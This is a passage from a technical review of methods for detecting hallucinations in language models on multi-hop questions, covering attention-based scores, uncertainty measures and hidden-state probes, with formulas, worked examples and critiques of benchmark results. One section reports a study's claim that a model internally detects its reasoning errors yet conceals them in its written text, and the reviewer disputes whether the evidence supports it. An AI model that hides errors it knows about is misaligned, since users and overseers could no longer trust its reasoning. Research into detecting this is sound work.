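The ratio depends on the number of tokens because the formula compares per-token averages. Suppose a head puts 90% of its attention on the context and 10% on five generated tokens. With 100 context tokens, the averages are 0.009 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.31. With 1,000 context tokens, the ratio falls to 0.04, even though the 90/10 split is unchanged. A probe trained on short passages may therefore give wrong results on a prompt with HotpotQA's ten paragraphs.

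Chuang and colleagues trained the probe on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's answers to 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and its summaries of 1,000 news articles. Neither dataset is multi-hop. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of the answers and summaries. In one test, the probe classified the marked stretches of text, and in a harder one, it classified every window of eight tokens. The table gives AUROC on held-out examples of the same task.

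| Detector | Questions, marked text | Summaries, marked text | Questions, windows | Summaries, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.912 | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.853 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.973 | 0.952 |

The paper describes the lookback probe as slightly better than the hidden-state probe, which is true for marked text in summaries. On windows, the hidden-state probe was ahead by about 0.10, and the lookback probe did better only when both were tested on a task they had not seen in training.

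### The log-determinant

The lookback ratio needs a boundary between context and generated text. Other methods summarise the *attention map*, the full table of weights for one head. This is a small map for three tokens:

| | to token 1 | to token 2 | to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| from token 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| from token 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Each row adds up to 1. The upper right corner contains only zeros because a token can't attend to later ones. If token 1 is the context and the model generated the other two, the last row gives a lookback ratio of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67.

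Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check*, proposed a score that needs no labelled answers. It uses the determinant, a single number that can be calculated from any square table. For a table with zeros above the diagonal, the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, so its logarithm is a sum. Dividing by the number of tokens T gives the score for one head:

score = (1/T) × [ ln a(1, 1) + ln a(2, 2) + … + ln a(T, T) ]

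In the example, the determinant is 1 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and the score is (0 − 0.92 − 1.20) / 3 = −0.71. The weights 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which describe how information moves between tokens, affect the score only indirectly. Each row must add up to 1, so more attention to other tokens leaves less for the diagonal.

Researchers disagree about whether high or low scores suggest hallucination. The detector in *LLM-Check* flags an answer if its score reaches a threshold, and *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) also associates hallucinations with higher scores. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) instead treats weak self-attention, which means a lower score, as a possible sign of hallucination.

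Length may contribute to the disagreement. If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the score would be about −1.5 for 10 tokens and −3.6 for 100, even after dividing by T. Wrong answers would then tend to score lower than right ones when they are longer, and higher when they are shorter. A probe trained on labelled answers can learn whether higher or lower scores indicate errors, but the original score's direction is fixed.

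### Laplacian eigenvalues

Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, treat the map as a network in which tokens are nodes and attention weights are links. They suspected that hallucinations go along with bottlenecks in the flow of information. Mathematicians often study bottlenecks with a network's *Laplacian*, which is defined here as:

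L = D − A

A is the attention map. D is a table with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, where the entry for token j is the average attention that the token receives:

d(j) = [ a(1, j) + a(2, j) + … + a(T, j) ] / number of non-zero weights in column j

The three columns of the example have three, two and one non-zero weights.

| Token | Column sum | Non-zero weights | d(j) | Attention to itself | Diagonal of L |
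|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 3 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The features are the *eigenvalues* of L, the values of λ for which subtracting λ from every diagonal entry makes the determinant 0. Subtracting D's off-diagonal zeros changes nothing above the diagonal, so L also has only zeros there, and its determinant is again the product of the diagonal entries:

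(−0.3 − λ) × (−0.1 − λ) × (0 − λ) = 0

A product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, −0.3, −0.1 and 0. The same is true for any number of tokens, so a program can take the eigenvalues directly from the diagonal without much computation.

The method keeps up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from each attention head. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, that is up to 102,400 numbers per answer. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique, reduces them to 512, and a linear probe makes a prediction from those. Probes that used all layers did better than probes that used any single layer.

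Binkowski and colleagues had three models answer questions from six datasets, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. The table gives the AUROC of the Laplacian probe. The only multi-hop set is HaluEval's question-answering part, whose questions come from HotpotQA.

| Test set | Multi-hop? | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Yes, from HotpotQA | 0.874 | 0.828 | 0.836 |
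| TriviaQA | Mostly not | 0.889 | 0.832 | 0.872 |
| NQ-Open | Mostly not | 0.827 | 0.693 | 0.826 |
| SQuADv2 | No | 0.791 | 0.757 | 0.795 |
| CoQA | No | 0.830 | 0.812 | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.829 | 0.787 | 0.777 |

For all three models, the attention-based detector scored 0.004 to 0.036 lower on HaluEval than on TriviaQA, but higher than on the other four sets. If needing a chain of facts makes HaluEval's questions harder for the detector, the effect is smaller than the differences among the single-fact sets.

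These features work much better with a trained probe. In this study, the original log-determinant score, which uses no probe, reached 0.49 to 0.59, while a probe given each head's log-determinant separately reached 0.69 to 0.85. In *MMD-Flagger*, Mitsuzawa and Garreau (2025) tested Laplacian eigenvalues without a trained probe by measuring how the eigenvalues changed when the model answered at different temperatures. On a set of multilingual claims that is not multi-hop, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 depending on the model and settings.

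### Attention sinks

Many heads direct much of their attention to a few tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text. Researchers call these tokens *attention sinks*. A token's *sink score* is the average attention it receives from itself and every later token. Counting tokens from 1 to T:

s(j) = [ a(j, j) + a(j + 1, j) + … + a(T, j) ] / (T − j + 1)

The scores in the example are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, which are the same as the d(j) values in the Laplacian calculation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, point out that this is true in general:

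eigenvalue for token j = s(j) − a(j, j)

The Laplacian features can be interpreted as measuring how strongly a token acts as an attention sink, minus its attention to itself. The eigenvalues don't record which later tokens supplied the attention, so they contain less information about bottlenecks than treating attention as a network would suggest.

The two methods can still select different tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is never above 0. In the example, it has the highest sink score and the lowest eigenvalue. The start marker's eigenvalue will therefore often not be among the largest, even though the marker is usually the strongest sink.

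SinkProbe, a 2026 detector, feeds the highest sink scores from each attention head to a linear probe. It was compared with other attention methods on four models and seven datasets, using the models' own answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Test set | Type of question | Log-determinants | Lookback | Laplacian | Sink scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Multi-hop, from HotpotQA | 0.817 | 0.836 | 0.837 | 0.847 |
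| TriviaQA | Mostly single-fact | 0.789 | 0.811 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| NQ-Open | Mostly single-fact | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.758 |
| SQuADv2 | Reading comprehension | 0.739 | 0.765 | 0.753 | 0.769 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.771 | 0.741 | 0.748 | 0.785 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic in several steps | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.845 |
| UMWP | Mathematical word problems | 0.809 | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.757 |

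Problems in GSM8K and UMWP may take several steps, but the model calculates with given numbers. They are not multi-hop in the sense of HotpotQA, where the model looks up one fact to find the next.

SinkProbe came first in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, usually by a small margin. On HaluEval with Llama-3.2-3B, it beat the next-best method, another detector based on the network of attention weights, by 0.001, while its score varied by about 0.008 between test splits. The researchers tried nine settings for the number of sink scores per head and reported the best result for each dataset. This gives SinkProbe a slight advantage over methods such as lookback, which have no such setting.

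Performance on HaluEval was again not consistently worse. In the 2026 results, the Laplacian probe scored slightly higher on HaluEval than on TriviaQA with both Llama models (0.837 against 0.824, and 0.878 against 0.874), but lower with Phi-3.5 (0.822 against 0.859) and Mistral-Nemo (0.831 against 0.860).

It is less clear why sinks would be related to errors. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that a hallucinating model shifts from using its input to relying on what it learned in training, and that sinks grow stronger as this happens. As Ferrando's team noted, a large attention weight has little effect if it multiplies a small vector. The probe in the 2026 study relied more on sinks with large vectors, at least in the middle layers, which is consistent with sinks affecting the computation. However, the 2026 team stresses that this is a correlation and that nobody has yet tested whether changing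 the sinks changes the error rate.

The tokens that act as sinks also make it hard to connect the signal to a chain of facts. The strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, and the top sinks were mainly special markers, spaces, punctuation and formatting, and seldom names or other meaningful words. SinkProbe can therefore predict that the answer about Wonder's mother is wrong without using the attention to "singer" or "Superstition".

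### RAUQ: carrying doubt forward

When a language model writes out its reasoning, uncertainty about one step doesn't lower its confidence in the next. RAUQ, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025), addresses this problem by combining token probabilities with attention, so that uncertainty about earlier tokens lowers the confidence of later ones. It needs no labelled answers.

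The idea of using attention patterns to detect errors came from an observation about Llama 3.1 8B. When asked what King Henry holds in a portrait, the model wrongly answered "falcon". One head in layer 29 attended steadily to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply. Across a sample of answers to TruthfulQA, the same kind of head attended more to the preceding token in correct answers than in incorrect ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers averaged over all heads, and it was close to zero for tokens more than two places back.

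The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, select the head that pays the most attention, on average, to the preceding token of the answer.
2. Calculate a confidence c(i) for each generated token. The first token's confidence is its probability, P(1), and each later one depends on the one before:

   c(i) = α P(i) + (1 − α) × a(i, i − 1) × c(i − 1)

3. Average −ln c(i) over the answer to get one uncertainty score per layer.
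4. Take the highest score among the middle layers.

P(i) is the probability of token i, and α sets how much it counts. For question answering, the team used α = 0.2.

In the earlier example with written reasoning, the model named Wonder with probability 0.6 or Jackson with 0.4, then gave the mother's name with probability 0.9 in either case. Suppose each name is one token, the mother's name follows immediately, and the selected head gives the preceding token a weight of 0.5. The confidence of the mother's name is then:

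after Wonder: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42

after Jackson: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.34

RAUQ preserves a difference that doesn't show in the probability of the final answer, but the difference shrinks quickly because every further token multiplies it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It starts at 0.2 for the singer's name, falls to 0.08 one token later and is only about 0.002 after five tokens. In a normal sentence, most of the uncertainty about the singer would be gone by the time the model named the mother. The low confidence of the singer's name would still count in the average, though less as the answer gets longer. If the model answers in a single pass, it doesn't write the singer's name, so RAUQ has no earlier uncertainty to carry forward.

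Vazhentsev and colleagues report that RAUQ outperformed 15 other uncertainty methods across four models and 12 datasets, while adding less than 1% to the running time. The datasets covered question answering, summarisation and translation. None requires chaining facts as HotpotQA does, although GSM8K's problems take several steps of arithmetic, so it is unknown how much the uncertainty carried over from earlier tokens helps detect a wrong bridge entity.

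### What a summary of the map leaves out

Only SAT Probe measures attention to particular parts of a question. The log-determinant, the Laplacian and the sink scores reduce each attention map to a few numbers, and maps that describe very different transfers of information between tokens can produce the same numbers. For example, two maps for four tokens could have identical first and second rows. Token 2 is the end of the description, where the model has identified the singer, and token 4 is the last token before the answer.

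| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| from token 3 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0 |
| from token 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |

In map A, the last token gives token 2 a weight of 0.4, so information about the bridge entity has a good chance of reaching the answer. In map B, the weight is only 0.1. But the two maps have the same column sums and diagonals, so all three methods give them identical values. A real detector combines hundreds of heads, and other heads may reveal the difference. Even then, it outputs only one risk score for the answer, which doesn't show whether the model failed to find the singer, pass his name on or recall his mother.

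Attention to a passage is also weak evidence that the model used it correctly. The lookback ratio treats all context tokens alike, so in HotpotQA's standard setting, a head that concentrates on the eight irrelevant paragraphs can have the same ratio as one that concentrates on the two relevant ones. A high ratio can also come from an attention sink in the prompt, such as the start marker. Even a model that attends to the right paragraph about the Diamond Head Classic can pick the wrong player from it.

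## Finding the wrong step in written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, a detector can score each step separately instead of giving the whole answer one risk score. A model asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" might write, "Michael Jackson sang 'Superstition'. Jackson's mother was Katherine." A high risk score on the first sentence would show where the reasoning went wrong.

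The difficulty is that the model writes each step with all the earlier ones in view. For a question x, reasoning steps r₁ to rₙ and an answer y, the probability of the whole response is:

P(r₁, …, rₙ, y | x) = P(r₁ | x) · P(r₂ | x, r₁) · … · P(y | x, r₁, …, rₙ)

Every term after the first is conditional on the previous steps, whether they are true or false, so naming the wrong singer need not lower the model's confidence in the next sentence.

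### Wrong answers and wrong steps

Predicting that the final answer is wrong is a different task from finding the first false step. The last row of the table covers a question about the singer's country of birth.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Final answer | First false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevie Wonder sang it | Wonder's mother was Lula | Right | None |
| Stevie Wonder sang it | Wonder's mother was Katherine | Wrong | Step 2 |
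| Michael Jackson sang it | Jackson's mother was Katherine | Wrong | Step 1 |
| Michael Jackson sang it | Jackson was born in the United States | Right | Step 1 |

A detector of wrong answers only has to give the second and third rows high scores, which it can do by recognising that the question is hard. Detecting wrong steps also requires telling those two rows apart and flagging the last one. AUROC for final answers doesn't measure this. A more direct measure would be how often the first false step gets the highest score in its chain. Guessing would succeed half the time in a two-step chain and a quarter of the time in a four-step chain.

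Such a test needs a label for every step. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had six models answer 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, each supplied with passages. Annotators labelled the reasoning by hand, comparing the hops in each response with those the question required. After the team dropped questions whose passages lacked the answer, 1,080 responses remained.

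On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models made exactly the required hops, all correct, in about 80% of responses. On MuSiQue, the larger models did so in only 45% to 65% of responses, but their answers were still right fairly often. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-R1.

These figures don't show how many right answers rest on a false step, because the most common fault was making extra hops, and an extra hop through an irrelevant paragraph may contain nothing false. Automatic labelling is also unreliable: a language model acting as judge agreed with the annotators on the category of reasoning error only 50% to 75% of the time. A detector tested against its labels would therefore be penalized for the judge's mistakes.

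### Right answers with false evidence

The last row of the table describes a common problem. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found right answers with wrong evidence in 31% of cases on JEMHopQA, a Japanese multi-hop dataset.

One question in the dataset is whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The dataset gives 1951 for Kurosawa and 1994 for Tarantino. A model that dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980, or to any other wrong year before 1994, still gives the right answer. A third of the questions in the study had yes-or-no answers, which a model can also get right by luck.

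Ishii and colleagues had models state their evidence as triples, such as (Kurosawa, first Academy Award, 1951), before answering. They sampled ten responses per question and kept the most frequent set of triples. The confidence of each triple e is the share of samples that contain it, and the lowest value becomes the score for the evidence:

confidence(e) = number of samples containing e / 10

evidence score = lowest confidence among the triples

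Suppose all ten samples answer "Kurosawa" and nine give 1994 for Tarantino, but only four give 1980 for Kurosawa and the rest give various other years. The answer has a confidence of 1.0, while the evidence scores 0.4.

The next table shows how well three scores identified correct answers supported by false evidence on 1,000 questions. The score in the middle column is a single confidence value that the model gave for its whole chain of evidence.

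| Model (AUROC) | Lowest triple | Whole chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The fairest comparison is between the answer's score and the lowest triple score, since both come from agreement among samples. Scoring the triples instead of the answer improved results by 0.15 to 0.19, and by 0.10 to 0.26 on 300 English questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

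Measuring agreement among samples requires no access to the model's internals. The team also tried one internal signal, the token probabilities of each triple, on two GPT-4.1 models. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.095 with token probabilities and 0.172 with sampling. For the smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the gap was smaller with sampling (0.096) than with token probabilities (0.140). The team did not use hidden states or attention.

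Some false triples appeared in all ten samples. Of 90 such cases, 49% gave a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 for 1871, and 38% confused similar names or things of the same kind. In another 10%, the model had copied a detail from the question. For example, when asked which of two cities has the azalea as its flower, it might confidently assign the azalea to the first. These errors resemble those from learned associations, which Cheang's team found hard to detect in single-fact questions.

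### How one step affects confidence in the next

When several whole responses are sampled, the model can name a different singer in each. A detector that reads a single response has to interpret each step's uncertainty, which earlier steps have already influenced. In *LoRU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this influence in two experiments.

In the first, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote out its hops for 100 questions from DeepSearchQA, a set of difficult information-seeking questions. For each hop, the team averaged −ln P over its tokens, where P is the token probability, once with the question and all previous hops in the prompt ("in-context") and once with the hop on its own ("isolated"). This gave 839 pairs of neighbouring hops.

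A hop's in-context uncertainty correlated at 0.456 with the in-context uncertainty of the hop before it, but at only 0.048 with that hop's isolated uncertainty. Uncertainty therefore seems to carry over from one hop to the next, which scoring each sentence separately would miss.

But much of the 0.456 correlation comes from differences between responses, since a model tends to be unsure throughout a hard question. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each response's average uncertainty, the correlation between neighbouring hops fell to 0.171, and for hops three or more places apart it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The subtraction lowers correlations in short chains, so the true correlation may be somewhat stronger. Neither figure can show that uncertainty about one hop causes uncertainty about the next.

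The second experiment changed the first hop. For two-hop questions from MuSiQue, the team inserted one of three answers to the first hop: the true one, a false one close to it in meaning, or a false one further away. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the second hop. The team scored this second answer twice, once after the written reasoning and once after a direct question with the first answer filled in. In the running example, they would compare the probability of "Katherine" after a line naming Jackson as the singer with its probability after "Who is Michael Jackson's mother?"

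shift = average ln P after the reasoning − average ln P after the direct question

Of 1,042 chains, 63.7% had a positive shift, meaning the reasoning made the model more confident in the same answer. The average shift was 0.30, which multiplies the typical token probability by about 1.35.

The shift did not differ reliably between true first answers and distant false ones, so a false first hop raised confidence about as much as a true one. The shift also had almost no correlation (0.023) with the model's uncertainty about the first answer. This supports the argument that the second hop can look sound after a wrong bridge entity. The evidence is not conclusive, because the experiment measured only changes in confidence, and the model may have been less confident overall about the false people it had to describe.

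### Ranking tokens against their neighbours

If context shifts the general level of uncertainty, the same value can mean different things in different places. LoRU, short for Local Relative Uncertainty, compares each token with the tokens just before it. The rank of token t is the share of the previous W tokens that were less uncertain, with ties counting as half:

rank(t) = [ number of lower values + ½ × number of equal values ] / W

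Suppose W is 4 and the token has an uncertainty of 0.5. If the previous four values were 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, its rank is 1, and it stands out. If they were 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, its rank is 0. The method sets W to 20 because the team found that the link between tokens' uncertainties weakens within a few positions.

The method uses the ranks to select or weight tokens, then computes the score from their original uncertainties. It has three variants. ScanTop finds the five-token stretch with the highest average rank and averages its uncertainties. PartitionTop divides the response into blocks of 20 tokens, picks the highest-ranked token in each block and averages their uncertainties. WeightedAgg keeps every token but gives more weight to sentences with high ranks.

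The "Superstition" example shows why this could help. Suppose the singer's name and the mother's name are one token each and fall in different blocks, and the other 38 tokens in those blocks have an uncertainty of 0.02 each. If the model gave Jackson a probability of 0.4 and Wonder 0.6, −ln P is 0.92 for Jackson's name and 0.51 for Wonder's. It is 0.11 for the mother's name in both cases.

| Chain | Average of all 40 tokens | PartitionTop |
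|---|---|---|
| Wonder, then Lula | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Jackson, then Katherine | 0.04 | 0.52 |

Both methods rank the wrong chain as riskier, but the gap in the plain average is so small that a few awkwardly worded phrases could reverse it.

The example assumes that the singer's name comes after the first 20 tokens. Earlier tokens have too few predecessors to get a rank, so ScanTop and PartitionTop normally skip them. If a model starts by naming the wrong singer, these variants could therefore skip the tokens that contain the mistake.

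Zhang and colleagues added LoRU to five existing uncertainty scores and tested it with three models on competition mathematics, DeepSearchQA and four-hop questions from MuSiQue, all without supplied passages. AUROC improved in 76.9% of 65 settings, with an average relative gain of 5.5%. Both figures are hard to credit to the method because they use the best of two or three variants in each setting, chosen after the results were known. If each variant were equally likely to help or harm, independently of the others, the better of two would beat the original score 75% of the time and the best of three 87.5%.

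PartitionTop alone gave more convincing results on MuSiQue, where it improved AUROC in 14 of 15 combinations of model and score. The table gives three of the five scores. TokUR estimates uncertainty by slightly perturbing the model's weights, MUR-Spike takes the largest jump in uncertainty from one step to the next, and MUR-Momentum takes a running average that favours recent steps.

| Score on four-hop MuSiQue | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 27B |
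|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| TokUR with PartitionTop | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| MUR-Spike | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| MUR-Spike with PartitionTop | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| MUR-Momentum | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| MUR-Momentum with PartitionTop | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Even after the improvement, these scores are close to chance, and some are below it. They may also be noisy. The precision figures suggest that the 4B model got only about 6% of the 458 questions right, so its AUROC would depend on fewer than 30 right answers.

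The ScanTop variant has weaker support. Combined with TokUR, it scored an average of 0.566 across nine settings, compared with 0.592 for TokUR alone and 0.548 for a random five-token stretch. None of these differences was statistically clear.

LoRU gives a risk score for the final answer, but the team did not test whether the tokens it selects are the false ones. They did measure entropy where a model first wrote the correct answer to one of MuSiQue's hops. Entropy at the first token of these answers was typically 1.8 to 3.4 times the median for the response. Names and other specific facts are uncertain even when they are right, so a locally high rank may only show that the model is about to state one.

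### The same detectors with and without reasoning

Cheng and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 set-ups. In a rough comparison using the seven detectors with results by dataset, AUROC fell about as often on HaluEval's multi-hop questions, taken from HotpotQA (99 of 168 set-ups), as on TriviaQA (98 of 168).

The size of the effect varies widely. This table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with a simple instruction to think step by step. Graders matched the text of each answer to the reference.

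| Detector | HaluEval, direct | HaluEval, reasoning | TriviaQA, direct | TriviaQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Contradictions between samples | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Hidden-state score | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Attention score | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

For this model, three of the five detectors improved on the HotpotQA questions, while four of the five got worse on TriviaQA. The pattern was different for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, whose perplexity score fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on HaluEval but only from 0.72 to 0.70 on TriviaQA. The results show no consistent sign that written reasoning does more harm when a question needs several facts.

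Stated confidence has the largest drop in the table, and one of the team's examples suggests why. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model wrote in its reasoning that its answer was "based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0, although the answer was wrong. Sampling still gave some sign of the error, because 3 of 15 further samples named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

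The hidden-state and attention scores in this study use fixed formulas and no labelled answers. Cheng and colleagues left out trained probes, which generally perform much better, so their results can't show whether written reasoning removes the traces of error that a probe would find.

### Hidden states during mathematical reasoning

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained linear probes on written solutions to mathematics problems. Each probe used the hidden state at the last token of a solution to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The team trained on only 100 problems and, for five models, also tested the probe on 200 new ones.

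| Model | AUROC, cross-validation on 100 problems | AUROC, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.884 | 0.852 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.95 comes from one model. The other models tested on new problems scored 0.72 to 0.85. Four more models, including one with 72 billion parameters that reached 0.977, have only cross-validation scores, which can be too high because the team used the same 100 problems to choose the layer. The smallest Qwen model scored almost 0.2 lower on new problems than in cross-validation.

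On Qwen2.5-3B, the probe still did much better than the alternatives. Agreement among five samples scored 0.82, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.72, and its stated confidence scored 0.67. The model rated its wrong solutions 4.55 out of 5 on average and its right ones 4.87.

The team then applied the probe after the first step alone. On 89 solutions, it scored 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 0.84. A text classifier that used only word frequencies from the first step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them in the text. The gap between the scores doesn't establish this, because word frequencies don't capture the mathematics, and a careful reader might have found clues that the classifier missed.

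They also report that the first step gives 98% of the performance of the full solution. The 98% is the ratio of the first step's 0.79 to 0.80, the score for full solutions on the same 89, not to the headline 0.95.

A first-step score also can't locate the first false step, because the label records only whether the final answer is correct, and the first step of a failed solution may be correct. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores of right and wrong solutions were furthest apart at the first step, which suggests that the probe was predicting failure. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 at the start to 0.38 later, which is consistent with evidence of the error building up.

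Any forecast partly reflects the difficulty of the problem. To test whether the risk scores reflect more than difficulty, the team sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions got higher scores in Qwen2.5-3B (0.48 against 0.28), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but only slightly higher scores in Qwen2.5-14B (0.50 against 0.45). In the DeepSeek model, right solutions scored slightly higher. Only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions, and the test covered whole solutions, so the first-step score could still mostly reflect difficulty.

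The team tried to use the signal to correct errors in four ways:

- They subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting cost Qwen2.5-3B 6 points.
- They sampled up to 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest risk score. With 12 samples, Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right this way and 75% by majority vote, although 88% of the problems had at least one right solution among the 12.
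- They asked the model to try again. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points. Revising only the answers known to be wrong raised it by 1 point.
- They copied hidden states from right solutions into new attempts. Replacing them outright cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and mixing the two sets of states equally cut it to 0%.

The paper calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal", but in a variation on the fourth experiment, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That model's accuracies are all consistent with a test of 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers. The failures are also weak evidence about whether the signal is causal. States copied from one solution may not match the text of another, and a mismatch could ruin the output regardless of the error signal.

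The model could check these solutions against numbers in the text, as with the planted arithmetic errors in the experiment by Goel's team, so the results may not carry over to factual recall. Neither this team nor the LoRU team tested a hidden-state probe on labelled steps of factual multi-hop questions. It is not yet known whether a probe would respond to a false claim such as "Michael Jackson sang 'Superstition'" as it does to a wrong sum.

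### Entropy at the first wrong token

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, examined exactly where reasoning first goes wrong. They used seven synthetic tasks, including multiplication, small coding problems and a problem about a coin that up to 50 people flip or leave alone. They listed the possible kinds of mistake for each task and found that one or two caused most of the failures. In the 50-person coin problem, 78.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors came from writing the wrong person's name.

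The team then compared the entropy of the next-token probabilities at these positions when the model was right and when it was wrong. The table gives the range of averages across the seven tasks.

| Model | Entropy when right | Entropy when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000–0.035 | 0.073–0.241 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.005–0.152 | 0.348–0.694 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.000–0.015 | 0.139–0.266 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.000–0.021 | 0.000–0.382 |

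Entropy was higher for errors than for correct tokens on every task except one, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.000 for both. Many of these values are still low. An average error in Qwen2.5-7B had an entropy of about 0.20, the same as when a model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05. The errors stand out mainly because the models were almost certain of the correct tokens.

This seems to contradict the experiment by Goel's team, in which the highest token entropy could not distinguish corrupted from clean arithmetic, but the two studies measured different things. Goel's team inserted the errors, so the model never had to choose a wrong number. Li and colleagues measured hesitation when the model chose wrongly, at a position they had already identified.

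Neither condition is easy to meet with factual questions. In the coin problem, the right name is in the prompt, and a competent model copies it with near certainty. In a closed-book chain, even the right bridge entity tends to have raised entropy, as the MuSiQue measurements showed. An entropy threshold would therefore flag many true statements, and it would miss the error when a model names Jackson as the singer with low entropy.

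Unlike Yuan's team, Li and colleagues corrected errors from inside the network. They identified eight to ten attention heads per model that promoted wrong tokens. When entropy passed a threshold, a small classifier chose three of these heads, and the method switched off each in turn and took a majority vote on the next token. Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 41.7% to 48.5%. The intervention affects single tokens at the point of error, whereas most of Yuan's attempts acted on the whole solution. The tasks differ too much to say whether this explains the better result.

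When the researchers gave the same method the true error positions instead of relying on entropy, accuracy reached 61.3%. The gain was almost three times as large as with entropy, so finding the wrong step was the main limit on correcting it.

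## How HotpotQA and similar benchmarks shape the results

A detector's AUROC depends on the questions and the grading as well as the signal it uses. Most multi-hop results so far come from HotpotQA, either directly or through HaluEval. Many HotpotQA questions can be answered without chaining facts together. With some mixes of questions, a detector can also score well just by recognising the kind of question.

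### How crowd workers wrote HotpotQA

Yang and colleagues started from the links between Wikipedia articles. If the first paragraph of one article links to another article, a question can often use the linked person, place or thing to connect facts from both. For example, the paragraph on the 2015 Diamond Head Classic mentions Buddy Hield, and the paragraph on Hield names his team. Crowd workers saw both paragraphs and wrote a question that was supposed to require both. Some links are useless for this, such as links to countries, because thousands of articles link to a country but have little else in common with it. The researchers therefore used only linked articles from categories they had checked by hand.

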